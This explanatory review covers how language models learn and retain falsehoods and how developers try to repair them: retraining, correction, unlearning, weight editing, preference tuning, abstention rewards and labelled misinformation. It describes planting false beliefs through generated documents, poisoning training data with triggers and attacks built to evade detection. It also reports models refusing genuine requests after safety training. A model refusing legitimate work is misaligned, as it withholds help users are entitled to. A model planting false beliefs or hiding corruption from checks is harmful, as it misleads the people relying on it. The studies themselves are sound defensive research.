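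The model will therefore recover the truth only if it can learn it from the remaining text. Training corpora have large gaps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that only 35% of the useful factual pages among the top five search results had reached the base model's training data. Filters had discarded another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been in the raw corpus. Other pages may supply some of the same facts, but a developer cannot assume that the corpus will contain a correct account once the false one is removed.

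If a developer deleted all 51 pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger, the ten debunkings would remain. If these name the bridge's real designer, the retrained model might learn the right name. If they only deny the forger's involvement, the model has no name to learn, and adding a page that names the real designer would help more than deleting another page.

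## Can a falsehood be removed after the model has learned it?

Retraining a large model from scratch for every falsehood costs too much. A developer who finds the pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger only after training can instead try to repair the finished model, and there are four main ways to do so.

| Repair | What the developer does | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training without the false text | Continues next-word training on other documents | A way to keep the false text out |
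| Correction | Trains the model on statements of the correct fact | The claim and the correct fact |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the model to reverse the effect of the false documents | The false documents |
| Editing | Changes selected weights (parameters) so that the model gives a new answer | The claim and the correct fact |

### A guessing game about capital cities

Tian and Rizoiu compared the first two repairs on models that had learned false capitals. They continued training each model on short statements about countries. For about a dozen of these countries, one copy's training data contained false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", while a matching copy's data had the true versions in the same positions.

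The researchers first checked which capital each model ranked higher as the completion of a sentence about the country. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters ranked the false capital higher in 96% to 100% of comparisons.

The next test was whether the models would use the false capitals in a game that the training text never mentioned. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, and it can tolerate one wrong answer.

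The models' answers led to the false capital far less often here, on 3% to 21% of boards, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more than after training on true statements. Other errors also increased. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell from 88% to 62%, and false capitals account for less than half of that drop. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be a third city.

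A model can also give a correct answer to one question and still use the falsehood in another. When the researchers asked a small Qwen model for the currency used in Chile's capital, it answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it named Berlin and gave the euro. Over 231 such questions, the model gave an answer that fitted the false city 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it answered directly. A developer who tests a repair with only one kind of question could easily miss what remains of the falsehood.

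### Waiting for the model to forget

In the capital-city experiment, the falsehoods did not fade after training on them stopped, even though neural networks often lose old knowledge as they learn new material. The researchers took three Qwen models that had been trained on the false capitals and gave them another 2,048 training updates on geography statements about other countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital went from 121 to 146 out of 165, rising in all three models.

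The false capitals may have survived because nothing in the new text contradicted them. The extra geography statements may also have strengthened the models' tendency to answer with a city. Results were similar in single runs with larger models. After further training on fresh text that left out the affected countries, Llama-3.1-8B still produced the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and Gemma-2-9B in all 12.

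In the bushfire study, the false count of 183 became rare as training went on, but the models mostly replaced it with 133, which was also wrong.

### Training on the correct fact

Correction worked much better on direct questions. After training on true statements, the same Llama and Gemma models gave the right capital in all 12 sentences. The effect on the game depended on how the Qwen models had learned the falsehoods. In one study, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the affected countries. In another, the models had been trained on 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones about each country.

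| Poisoned Qwen models | False statements replaced true ones | False statements stood beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the true capital after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |

In the first study, the corrected models did no better than chance, which is 12.5% when picking a city at random. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models had also done well in the game before the correction, so the damage appeared only when correction followed the false training.

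The models seem to have lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, rather than kept the false capitals. They said "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. They did badly even on questions where Paris and Berlin were in the same group, which have the same answer whichever city the model takes to be the capital. They also picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

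The collapse may be specific to this set-up. It occurred in all three runs, but all three used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on a narrow set of repeated sentences. Six of the nine combinations of model and subject that the researchers planned to test failed the game before any training on falsehoods. Llama models that had never been trained on a false capital also became worse at the game after correction, so the correction itself could be the cause there.

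The milder result is more relevant to popular misconceptions, because a web corpus usually contains the truth alongside the falsehood. Game accuracy fell by about 6 points, and the difference between poisoned and clean models was positive in some runs and negative in others. But the corrected models still showed a trace of the falsehood. When told to play as if the false capital were correct, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, while models that had never learned it chose it on 72.

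### Reversing the effect of the documents

Unlearning uses the false documents themselves. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective, making each word of those documents less probable. Most methods also continue ordinary training on other text to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since a probability can always fall further. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the probability falls. For each word of a false document, it minimises

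loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the word's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The slope of this loss with respect to the logarithm of the probability is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), so β controls how quickly the slope shrinks as r falls. With β = 1, the slope starts at 1, then falls to 0.18 when the word is a tenth as probable as it was before unlearning and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. For gradient ascent, the slope stays at 1.

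*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning false facts restores a model's knowledge of the true ones. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version of the test, each passage mixed five false facts with four true ones about other subjects, and the training lowered the model's accuracy on 1,051 facts about the 50 people from 65.8% to 45.7%. The researchers then gave each unlearning method the same passages, but no text with the correct facts. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested a method that pushes the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from what they were before unlearning (KL divergence).

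The first three results columns cover facts the model knew before the false training but got wrong afterward. The last column covers facts it still got right afterward.

| Method | Correct answer returned | Different wrong answer | No change | Surviving facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |

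All three methods removed most of the false answers, so a test that measured only their removal would have rated the methods about equally. But gradient ascent usually replaced them with another falsehood, and it reduced overall accuracy to 35.3%, lower than the false passages had left it. NPO raised accuracy to 63.4%, close to the original level.

NPO's success shows that the correct facts were still in the model. It worked best for kinds of fact the model had learned well, such as citizenship, and often failed for those it had learned less well, such as causes of death. If a model never learned who designed the Tarrow Bridge, unlearning the forger story can't supply the right name.

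The test also made unlearning easier than it would be in practice. The model learned the truth first and the falsehoods last, whereas pretraining mixes the two. The researchers confined both the false training and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. When they corrupted the model more broadly, by swapping the names of five of the famous people into unrelated Wikipedia passages, accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the three methods raised it above 33%.

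Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a checkpoint from before the model saw the false documents. They train that older copy on the false documents alone and record how its weights change. They then subtract a multiple of this change from the finished model:

repaired weights = final weights − α × (change caused by the false documents)

The multiplier α controls the strength of the repair. This method often did better than existing ones, even when the model had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens between the checkpoint and the false documents. For pretraining data, though, the developer would need a checkpoint from before the first of the 51 forger pages, which could be very early in training.

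Unlearning can also hide a claim without erasing it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three language models. Much of the "forgotten" knowledge came back when the researchers emphasised the keywords in a question, without changing the weights. Methods that penalised every word of the target text damaged the models' general abilities. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that pushing down the probability of particular words disrupts the words that follow and makes the text less coherent. Its method instead fine-tunes the model on newly written text, which makes unlearning more like correction.

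### When some of the false documents are missing

The unlearning tests above supplied every false document, but a real search would probably miss some. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one test, they added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same label, so the classifier learned to apply that label to anything with the patch. They then identified only some of the altered images to each repair method.

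Retraining from scratch without the identified images, normally the standard that unlearning methods try to match, brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the bad images. Those that remained were enough to teach the model the same error again. One method, selective synaptic dampening, worked with only 10% identified. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad images than to the rest of the data. This also lowered accuracy on normal images by about 9 points on one dataset and 3 on another.

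The same method failed completely when the researchers swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. The likely reason they found was that a few weights mattered far more to the patched images than to other images, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more widely across the weights. Retraining did help in this test, and it helped steadily as the researchers identified more of the wrong labels.

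A false belief about a bridge could resemble either of these errors, so the 80% figure doesn't transfer directly to language models. Still, a developer who unlearned only the eight or so forger pages found by the ten-result embedding search, about 16% of the total, would be relying on the method to generalise to the rest.

Finding all the bad data doesn't guarantee that a model can unlearn it. *MUBox* (2025) gave unlearning methods every corrupted example in an image dataset, and the results still varied with the type and amount of corruption. One method kept the classifier's general accuracy while unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not while unlearning 5,000.

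In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) ran the closest test of tracing followed by unlearning in language models. They corrupted 2.5% to 50% of the examples used to fine-tune summarisation models, sometimes by changing names or numbers in the summaries. Their system uses influence scores to find the examples that most affect the model, checks those for signs of tampering, such as contradicting the article, and applies gradient ascent to unlearn the ones it flags. On average, this restored 85.3% of the models' original behaviour with a quarter to a sixth of the computing resources needed for retraining. The usual score for overlap with human-written summaries barely changed.

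Between 85% and 92% of the examples the system flagged were corrupted, and the rest were false alarms. These percentages don't measure how many corrupted examples the system missed. The recovery figure averages over several kinds of attack, including insults and reversed sentiment, which may be easier to detect than a wrong date. When the researchers designed attacks to evade the system, recovery fell to between 78% and 82%.

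### Editing the answer directly

A developer can edit a claim in a model without any documents, by stating the claim as a subject, a relation and an answer, then supplying a new answer. In an example from *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the edit changes the name of OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever, which is outdated, to Jakub Pachocki.

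ROME, one of the methods they tested, treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer takes in a list of numbers that represents the subject, called a key, and returns another list, called a value, which helps to determine the answer. The developer first finds a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. The method then makes the smallest change to the layer's weights that causes the subject's key, k*, to return v* instead of its old value, v. In simplified form, the effect on any key k is

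new value for k = old value for k + (v* − v) × (k* · k)/(k* · k*)

For the edited subject, the fraction is 1, so the layer returns exactly v*. For a key that has nothing in common with k*, the fraction is 0 and the value stays the same. If another key has a fraction of 0.3, its value shifts by 30% of the edit, which is one way an edit can alter unrelated facts. The full method adjusts the fraction using statistics from ordinary text, so that the values for common keys change less.

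Editing looked almost perfect in earlier tests, partly because the models could already answer many of the questions. Llama2-7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular test sets correctly before any editing. Huang and colleagues instead tested editing on questions the models had answered wrongly, about 2,000 for each of three models. One fine-tuning method that had scored about 100% on the older tests corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the models.

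The two most successful methods did not change the original weights. One put the correct fact in the prompt, but models often abandoned it when a user said the answer was wrong. The other stored the fact in a separate memory that the model consulted, which made models worse at other kinds of question about the same fact, such as rephrased or multiple-choice versions.

An edited model should also update whatever follows from the new fact. If the chief scientist is now Pachocki, the chief scientist's birthplace should change from Russia to Poland. On questions like this, most of the methods left models less accurate than before the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) had already tested whether edits update related facts, using a test set called RippleEdits. Leading methods often failed to make consistent changes, and stating the new fact in the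 prompt worked best. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to spread edits using logical rules, still describes this kind of reasoning as the hardest part of the problem.

### How firmly models hold a learned claim

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth by checking whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They compared three ways of teaching a model 24 false claims: a persuasive prompt, the editing method AlphaEdit, and the training on generated documents that had taught a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

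AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It could change one consequence of a claim but rarely produced a consistent set of answers. Prompting worked in related tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to fix this by training models to accept facts listed in their instructions. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the facts when challenged over several turns.

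The claims learned from documents were much harder to dislodge, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Models usually stuck to these claims even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also defended the claims in debates with another model. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made no consistent difference. At one point, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the false figure of 450°F.

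The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal state. The strictest version identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's internal state to identify its false claims.

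These results suggest that asking a model to check its own answer won't remove a well-learned falsehood. A better correction might be to replace the forger story with many different documents about the bridge's real designer, because varied documents taught claims more deeply than paraphrases of a single description did. However, Slocum and colleagues planted false claims over true ones and did not test the reverse.

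The method needs care even when the new claim is true. The models tended to bring up the new claim in answer to unrelated questions unless ordinary web pages were mixed into the training and each generated document began with a marker.

### Where tracing helps

A developer who knows that a model names a forger as the bridge's designer, and knows the right name, can correct or edit the model without finding any of the 51 pages. These repairs also apply to fabrications. Tracing could still improve the repairs by showing which versions of the story the model was trained on, so that the corrections address every version.

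Unlearning requires the documents, and finding the exact false sentences may also help. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the KL method only the false facts, without the unrelated material in the same passages, accuracy after unlearning rose from 42% to 58%. The same change raised accuracy from 35% to 48% for gradient ascent but lowered it from 63% to 60% for NPO.

The case for tracing is strongest when a developer can identify bad text but doesn't know all the falsehoods it contains, or what the correct facts are. For example, a website might have published thousands of invented medical claims, and experts would need a long time to write a correction for each. A search for such text might begin with the method in *Delta-Influence* (2024), which used influence functions to trace an error to corrupted training examples, starting from as little as one affected test case. Retraining without those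 examples removed the error. The experiments used image classifiers and deliberate attacks, and nobody appears to have repeated them with misinformation that a language model learned in pretraining.

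## How does removal compare with training the model to be truthful?

Deleting documents and editing weights deal with particular falsehoods. A developer can also train a model to be more truthful in general by favouring true answers over false ones, rewarding "I don't know" over a wrong answer, or showing it false claims labelled as false. These methods usually don't require searching the pretraining corpus, and they can reduce guesses, which have no source to delete.

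### Favouring the true answer

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. It measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model:

margin = log(P(better)/P(worse)) in the new model − log(P(better)/P(worse)) in the frozen copy

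The loss is −log σ(β × margin), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss shrinks as the margin grows.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model to be more truthful. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, an automatic measure scored their truthfulness, and any two answers with different scores became a training pair. Ten biographies of the same person could therefore supply up to 45 pairs.

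Ordinary preference data can make a model less truthful, because people often prefer a fluent wrong answer to a brief correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tried to fix this with F-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). They used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as factual or not, and had a language model insert plausible false claims into true answers to create more pairs. If the preferred answer was false and the other true, they swapped the two. For pairs with one true and one false answer, they also subtracted a fixed penalty from the margin, so that training continued to strengthen the model's preference for the true answer after it had begun to favour it.

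The table shows results for four of the seven trained models. Each percentage is the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO improved six of the seven models but made Gemma-2-2B worse, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The main results also leave out abstention, so some of the improvement could come from answers that contain less information.

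A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA avoids this problem because the model has to pick an answer. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer on 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Preference tuning can therefore reduce popular misconceptions, which are also among the best candidates for removal.

### Preference tuning against reinforcement learning

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model improves. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, then continued with one method or the other. They scored long answers by splitting them into claims and searching the web for support, and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

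| Training | Claims without support | Supported claims per answer | Answers judged better than the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 44.1% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 32.2% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The two methods reduced unsupported claims almost equally well, but a judge model usually preferred the original model's answers to those from DPO. Long answers have no simple abstention rate, because a model can leave out a doubtful claim without any sign that it did.

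Reinforcement learning did better on quality because its reward also covered relevance. In an early experiment without the relevance reward, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he is an immigration lawyer and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding accuracy and the number of supported claims, but not relevance, reduced unsupported claims to 25.5%, but the judge preferred only 36.9% of the answers.

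Reinforcement learning can also make models less truthful if developers use it only to improve reasoning. In the same tests, 55% of claims from DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, lacked support, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes rewarding the model for each sentence of its reasoning that the evidence supports, as well as for its final answer.

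### Rewarding "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward with three values instead:

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

During training, the model makes a group of several attempts at each question. An attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The table shows three example groups of four attempts. The last three columns show each reward minus the group's average, before the method rescales the differences.

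| Four attempts at one question | Average reward | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one declined, one wrong | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| One declined, three wrong | −0.75 | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Four wrong | −1 | – | – | 0 |

Training therefore discourages abstention when the model can often answer correctly, and encourages it when the model's other attempts at a question are wrong.

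The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions and tested it on four. The table shows the average results without a search tool. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | False-statement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
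| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for questions the model always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning that scores abstention as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and lost only about one right answer per hundred questions. Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" produced nearly as many abstentions but did not improve the false-statement rate, so on average the model was no better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. The model trained this way also declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, while TruthRL declined 3% and got 85% right.

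The benefit varied between models. After TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 69% of the questions and answered 18.6% correctly, down from 22.7% before. For both models, about 40% of the answers they still gave were false.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler reward. A response scores 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Declining to answer therefore scores the same as answering correctly. The training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to discourage it from declining everything.

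On two sets of short questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6% of all questions. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had learned to withhold answers without forgetting them. In long responses, 45.8% of claims were false after this training, compared with 66.9% after DPO. (The paper gives the original rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another.)

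### How large the penalty should be

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, answering raises the model's expected score when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose letting a user raise this threshold to t by increasing the penalty to t/(1 − t). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by choosing a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. In their preliminary tests, how often the model declined hardly depended on the threshold, and it declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to make models follow thresholds stated in the prompt.

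Wu and colleagues then trained the model to state a confidence p with its answer, and left the decision about whether to show the answer to a separate rule. They used the reward

reward = 2p × c − p²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.27 on average, while claiming 30% earns 0.09. Exaggerating confidence therefore doesn't pay.

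After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on mathematics alone, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70% on SimpleQA. The published scores imply that withholding every answer with less than 50% confidence would reduce wrong answers from at least 80% of questions to at most 46%. But better calibration can't supply missing facts, and the model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so at least 89% of the answers it still gave would be false.

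A fixed penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline questions it could answer correctly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested penalties on problems with numerical answers, which the original model got right about 70% of the time, making the break-even penalty 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. With a slightly higher penalty, the model kept answering, because within 40 training steps it had become accurate enough to score better by answering than by declining. At four times the break-even penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved, so its decision to decline depended on more than its chance of solving the problem.

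*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) recommends moderate rewards for abstaining, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Falsehoods the model never doubts

If a model names the forger in every attempt at the Tarrow Bridge question, every attempt earns −1. Each reward then equals the average, as in the last row of the table of four attempts, so the model learns nothing from that question. Abstention rewards may therefore be least effective against consistent false beliefs, the errors removal is meant to fix.

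Training on other questions could still help indirectly. In Wei and colleagues' tests, TruthRL reduced false answers, even those to which the model gave a high probability. But Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" worked less well on the models' most confident errors than on the rest. Neither study separated these errors by whether the model had learned them from false documents.

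DPO avoids this problem if someone writes the better answer, since the model doesn't have to produce it first. The problem remains for methods that choose both answers from the model's own attempts, because all the attempts may contain the same falsehood.

### Labelling falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose fine-tuning models on false claims that are labeled false and paired with a correction. They call this "model immunization" and recommend that such material make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. They argue that filtering out a falsehood does not teach a model to reject it, and that it leaves behind common features of misinformation, such as invented citations and questions with a false premise, which a model could apply to new claims.

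To test the idea, they took 1,611 claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and added 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers, so the claims made up 5% of the examples. They fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on TruthfulQA and on 200 false claims that were not in the training data.

| Average of four models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
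| TruthfulQA accuracy | 40.1% | 52.5% |
| False claims rejected | 45.8% | 76.0% |

Scores on the MMLU exam fell by only half a point on average. In a separate test, models trained on health claims alone rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political claims, so some of the effect carries over to new subjects. Raising the share of labelled claims to 20% brought little further benefit and lowered one model's MMLU score by 3.2 points.

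The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunised models might refuse legitimate questions, but leave this to future work. They also report no comparison with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning itself.

Labeling a claim as false might also fail to stop a model from learning it. Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison". A model could reject the sentence "A convicted forger designed the Tarrow Bridge" and still name the forger when someone asks who designed the bridge. The TruthfulQA results are some evidence that the training did not spread misconceptions in general, but nobody asked the models indirect questions about the 1,611 claims.

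Related evidence suggests that weak signals of doubt have little effect. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents stating false claims, it made little difference whether the documents cited real people and institutions, fictional ones or none. How consistently and directly the documents stated the claims mattered more. All the documents presented the claims as true, so the result applies to hints about credibility rather than to explicit corrections.

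### The cost to genuine requests

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with simulated tools would act on false notices, such as a request for payment, which the immunization study did not measure. They fine-tuned two models on 249 invented false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the right action. A control version of each model was trained only on genuine notices. In the test, the models rated the credibility of 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests before acting on each.

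| Model | Training | Harmful requests carried out | Genuine requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| | False and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| | False and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |

Gemma had the lowest rate of harmful actions, but it failed to carry out about one in six genuine requests. Llama failed on far fewer genuine requests. Without the question about credibility, genuine requests were hardly affected, but much of the protection against harmful requests was lost. Llama then carried out 70.9% of harmful requests, and its results varied widely between training runs.

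The control is relevant to removal because its fine-tuning data contained no false notices. After training, the control models were more willing to act on false notices than before. The clean data taught them to comply because, unlike the labelled examples, it contained nothing to refuse. However, the study measured actions rather than factual answers, and the two can differ. Before any training, five models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated as untrustworthy.

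A warning in the prompt took fewer resources but could be just as indiscriminate. It reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out from 29% to 7%, but also reduced the share of genuine requests it carried out from 89% to 48%.

### Labelling sources

Another approach is to tell the model who made each claim and let it learn whom to trust. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". The data also included examples of the chatbots' behaviour, which matched one source more often than the other. When tested, the models followed the more reliable source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) makes a similar case.

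This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that credibility hardly mattered. The results probably differ because the model could learn from examples in the chatbot data how reliable each of the two sources was, whereas the other documents contained no evidence of whether the institutions they cited were reliable. A label such as a website's name may therefore help only if the corpus contains enough evidence of how often that website is right.

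Source labels would have to be in the text before training, so this method needs access to the corpus, as removal does, but it would not need a list of every false page. If one website published thousands of invented medical claims, the model might learn to discount all of them after training on text that contradicts some. So far, the evidence comes from fine-tuning on artificial examples.

### Abstention in current models

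The leading models already decline many questions they can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' test is 4% of the questions it did not get fully right, so its wrong answers make up less than 4% of all the questions. The score alone doesn't show which training method produced it.

A model that answers more factual questions correctly isn't necessarily better at declining the ones it would get wrong. In Wu and colleagues' tests of 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44%. But a right answer from GPT-5 had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance would be 50%.

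### Removal and training side by side

| | Removing documents and retraining | Preference tuning | Rewarding abstention | Labelling falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it can reach | Learned falsehoods whose pages a search can find | Errors for which someone can supply a better answer | Mainly guesses | Falsehoods similar to the labelled ones |
| Needs the corpus? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main cost | Search and retraining | Pairs of answers with reliable labels | Many attempts per question, and a way to check them | Fact-checked claims with corrections |
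| Side effects | Lost facts and new guesses | Sometimes less helpful answers | Declining questions the model could answer | Possible refusal of true claims and genuine requests |
| Durability | Missed or newly published copies can restore the falsehood | Little tested | Later training that rewards only right answers can undo it | New falsehoods require new examples |
| Evidence | Retraining tests, mostly on true or planted facts | Several models, mostly with automatic graders | Counts of right, wrong and declined answers on several tests | Small models and few tests for excessive refusal |

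The compute required varies a great deal. Chaduvula and colleagues used at most four processors to train each model, and their best model got most of the benefit from a quarter of the data. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used 40 processors, all more powerful, to train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and another 32 to check the model's claims. Pretraining a large model again would take much more compute than either.

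No study appears to have compared removal from pretraining data with any of these methods on the same model and questions. The closest comparisons come from smaller experiments. Luo and colleagues found that replacing fine-tuning responses with abstentions worked better than deleting them. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, correcting the false posts worked better than leaving them out on some measures and worse on others.

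A fair test would start with falsehoods that a model repeats consistently and trace them to their source documents. Researchers would then train one copy of the model without those documents and another on the full data, followed by preference tuning or abstention rewards for the second copy. They would ask both copies the same new questions and count right, wrong and declined answers. Abstention training would probably do better on questions about rare facts, but the result for widespread myths is much harder to predict.

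### Using traced falsehoods for training

A developer can use both tracing and training. If a search turns up only a few of the pages that present the forger story as true, deleting them may not remove the story from the model. But the developer can learn the false claim from even one of these pages, and may find different versions of it in the others.

The developer could then make preference pairs that rank the real designer above the forger. If nobody knows who designed the bridge, "I don't know" could be the better answer. Chaduvula and colleagues had to invent false answers for many of their pairs, whereas traced pages would supply falsehoods from the model's own training data. These pairs would also affect a model that names the forger every time, which an abstention reward might not.

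Tracing could also improve the checkers. The method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compares answers with retrieved web pages. If those pages repeated the forger story, the checker would penalise the true answer and reward the false one. A developer who had already traced the story could exclude those pages from the checker's collection, which would take much less compute than retraining a model without them.

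The new examples would need to include true statements about the bridge and about real forgers, or the model might learn to deny anything that links such subjects. The developer should also test the model with indirect questions, because some of the corrected models in the capital-city experiments failed them.

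## Could developers trace and remove falsehoods in deployed models?

In at least two cases, people have traced a chatbot's falsehood to the text where it probably began. Nobody has shown that a developer then removed that text from a model's training data, and one of the two falsehoods may not have come from training data.

### A technique that doesn't exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, found more examples through Google Scholar. He suspected they came from a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across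 the page would have joined the words.

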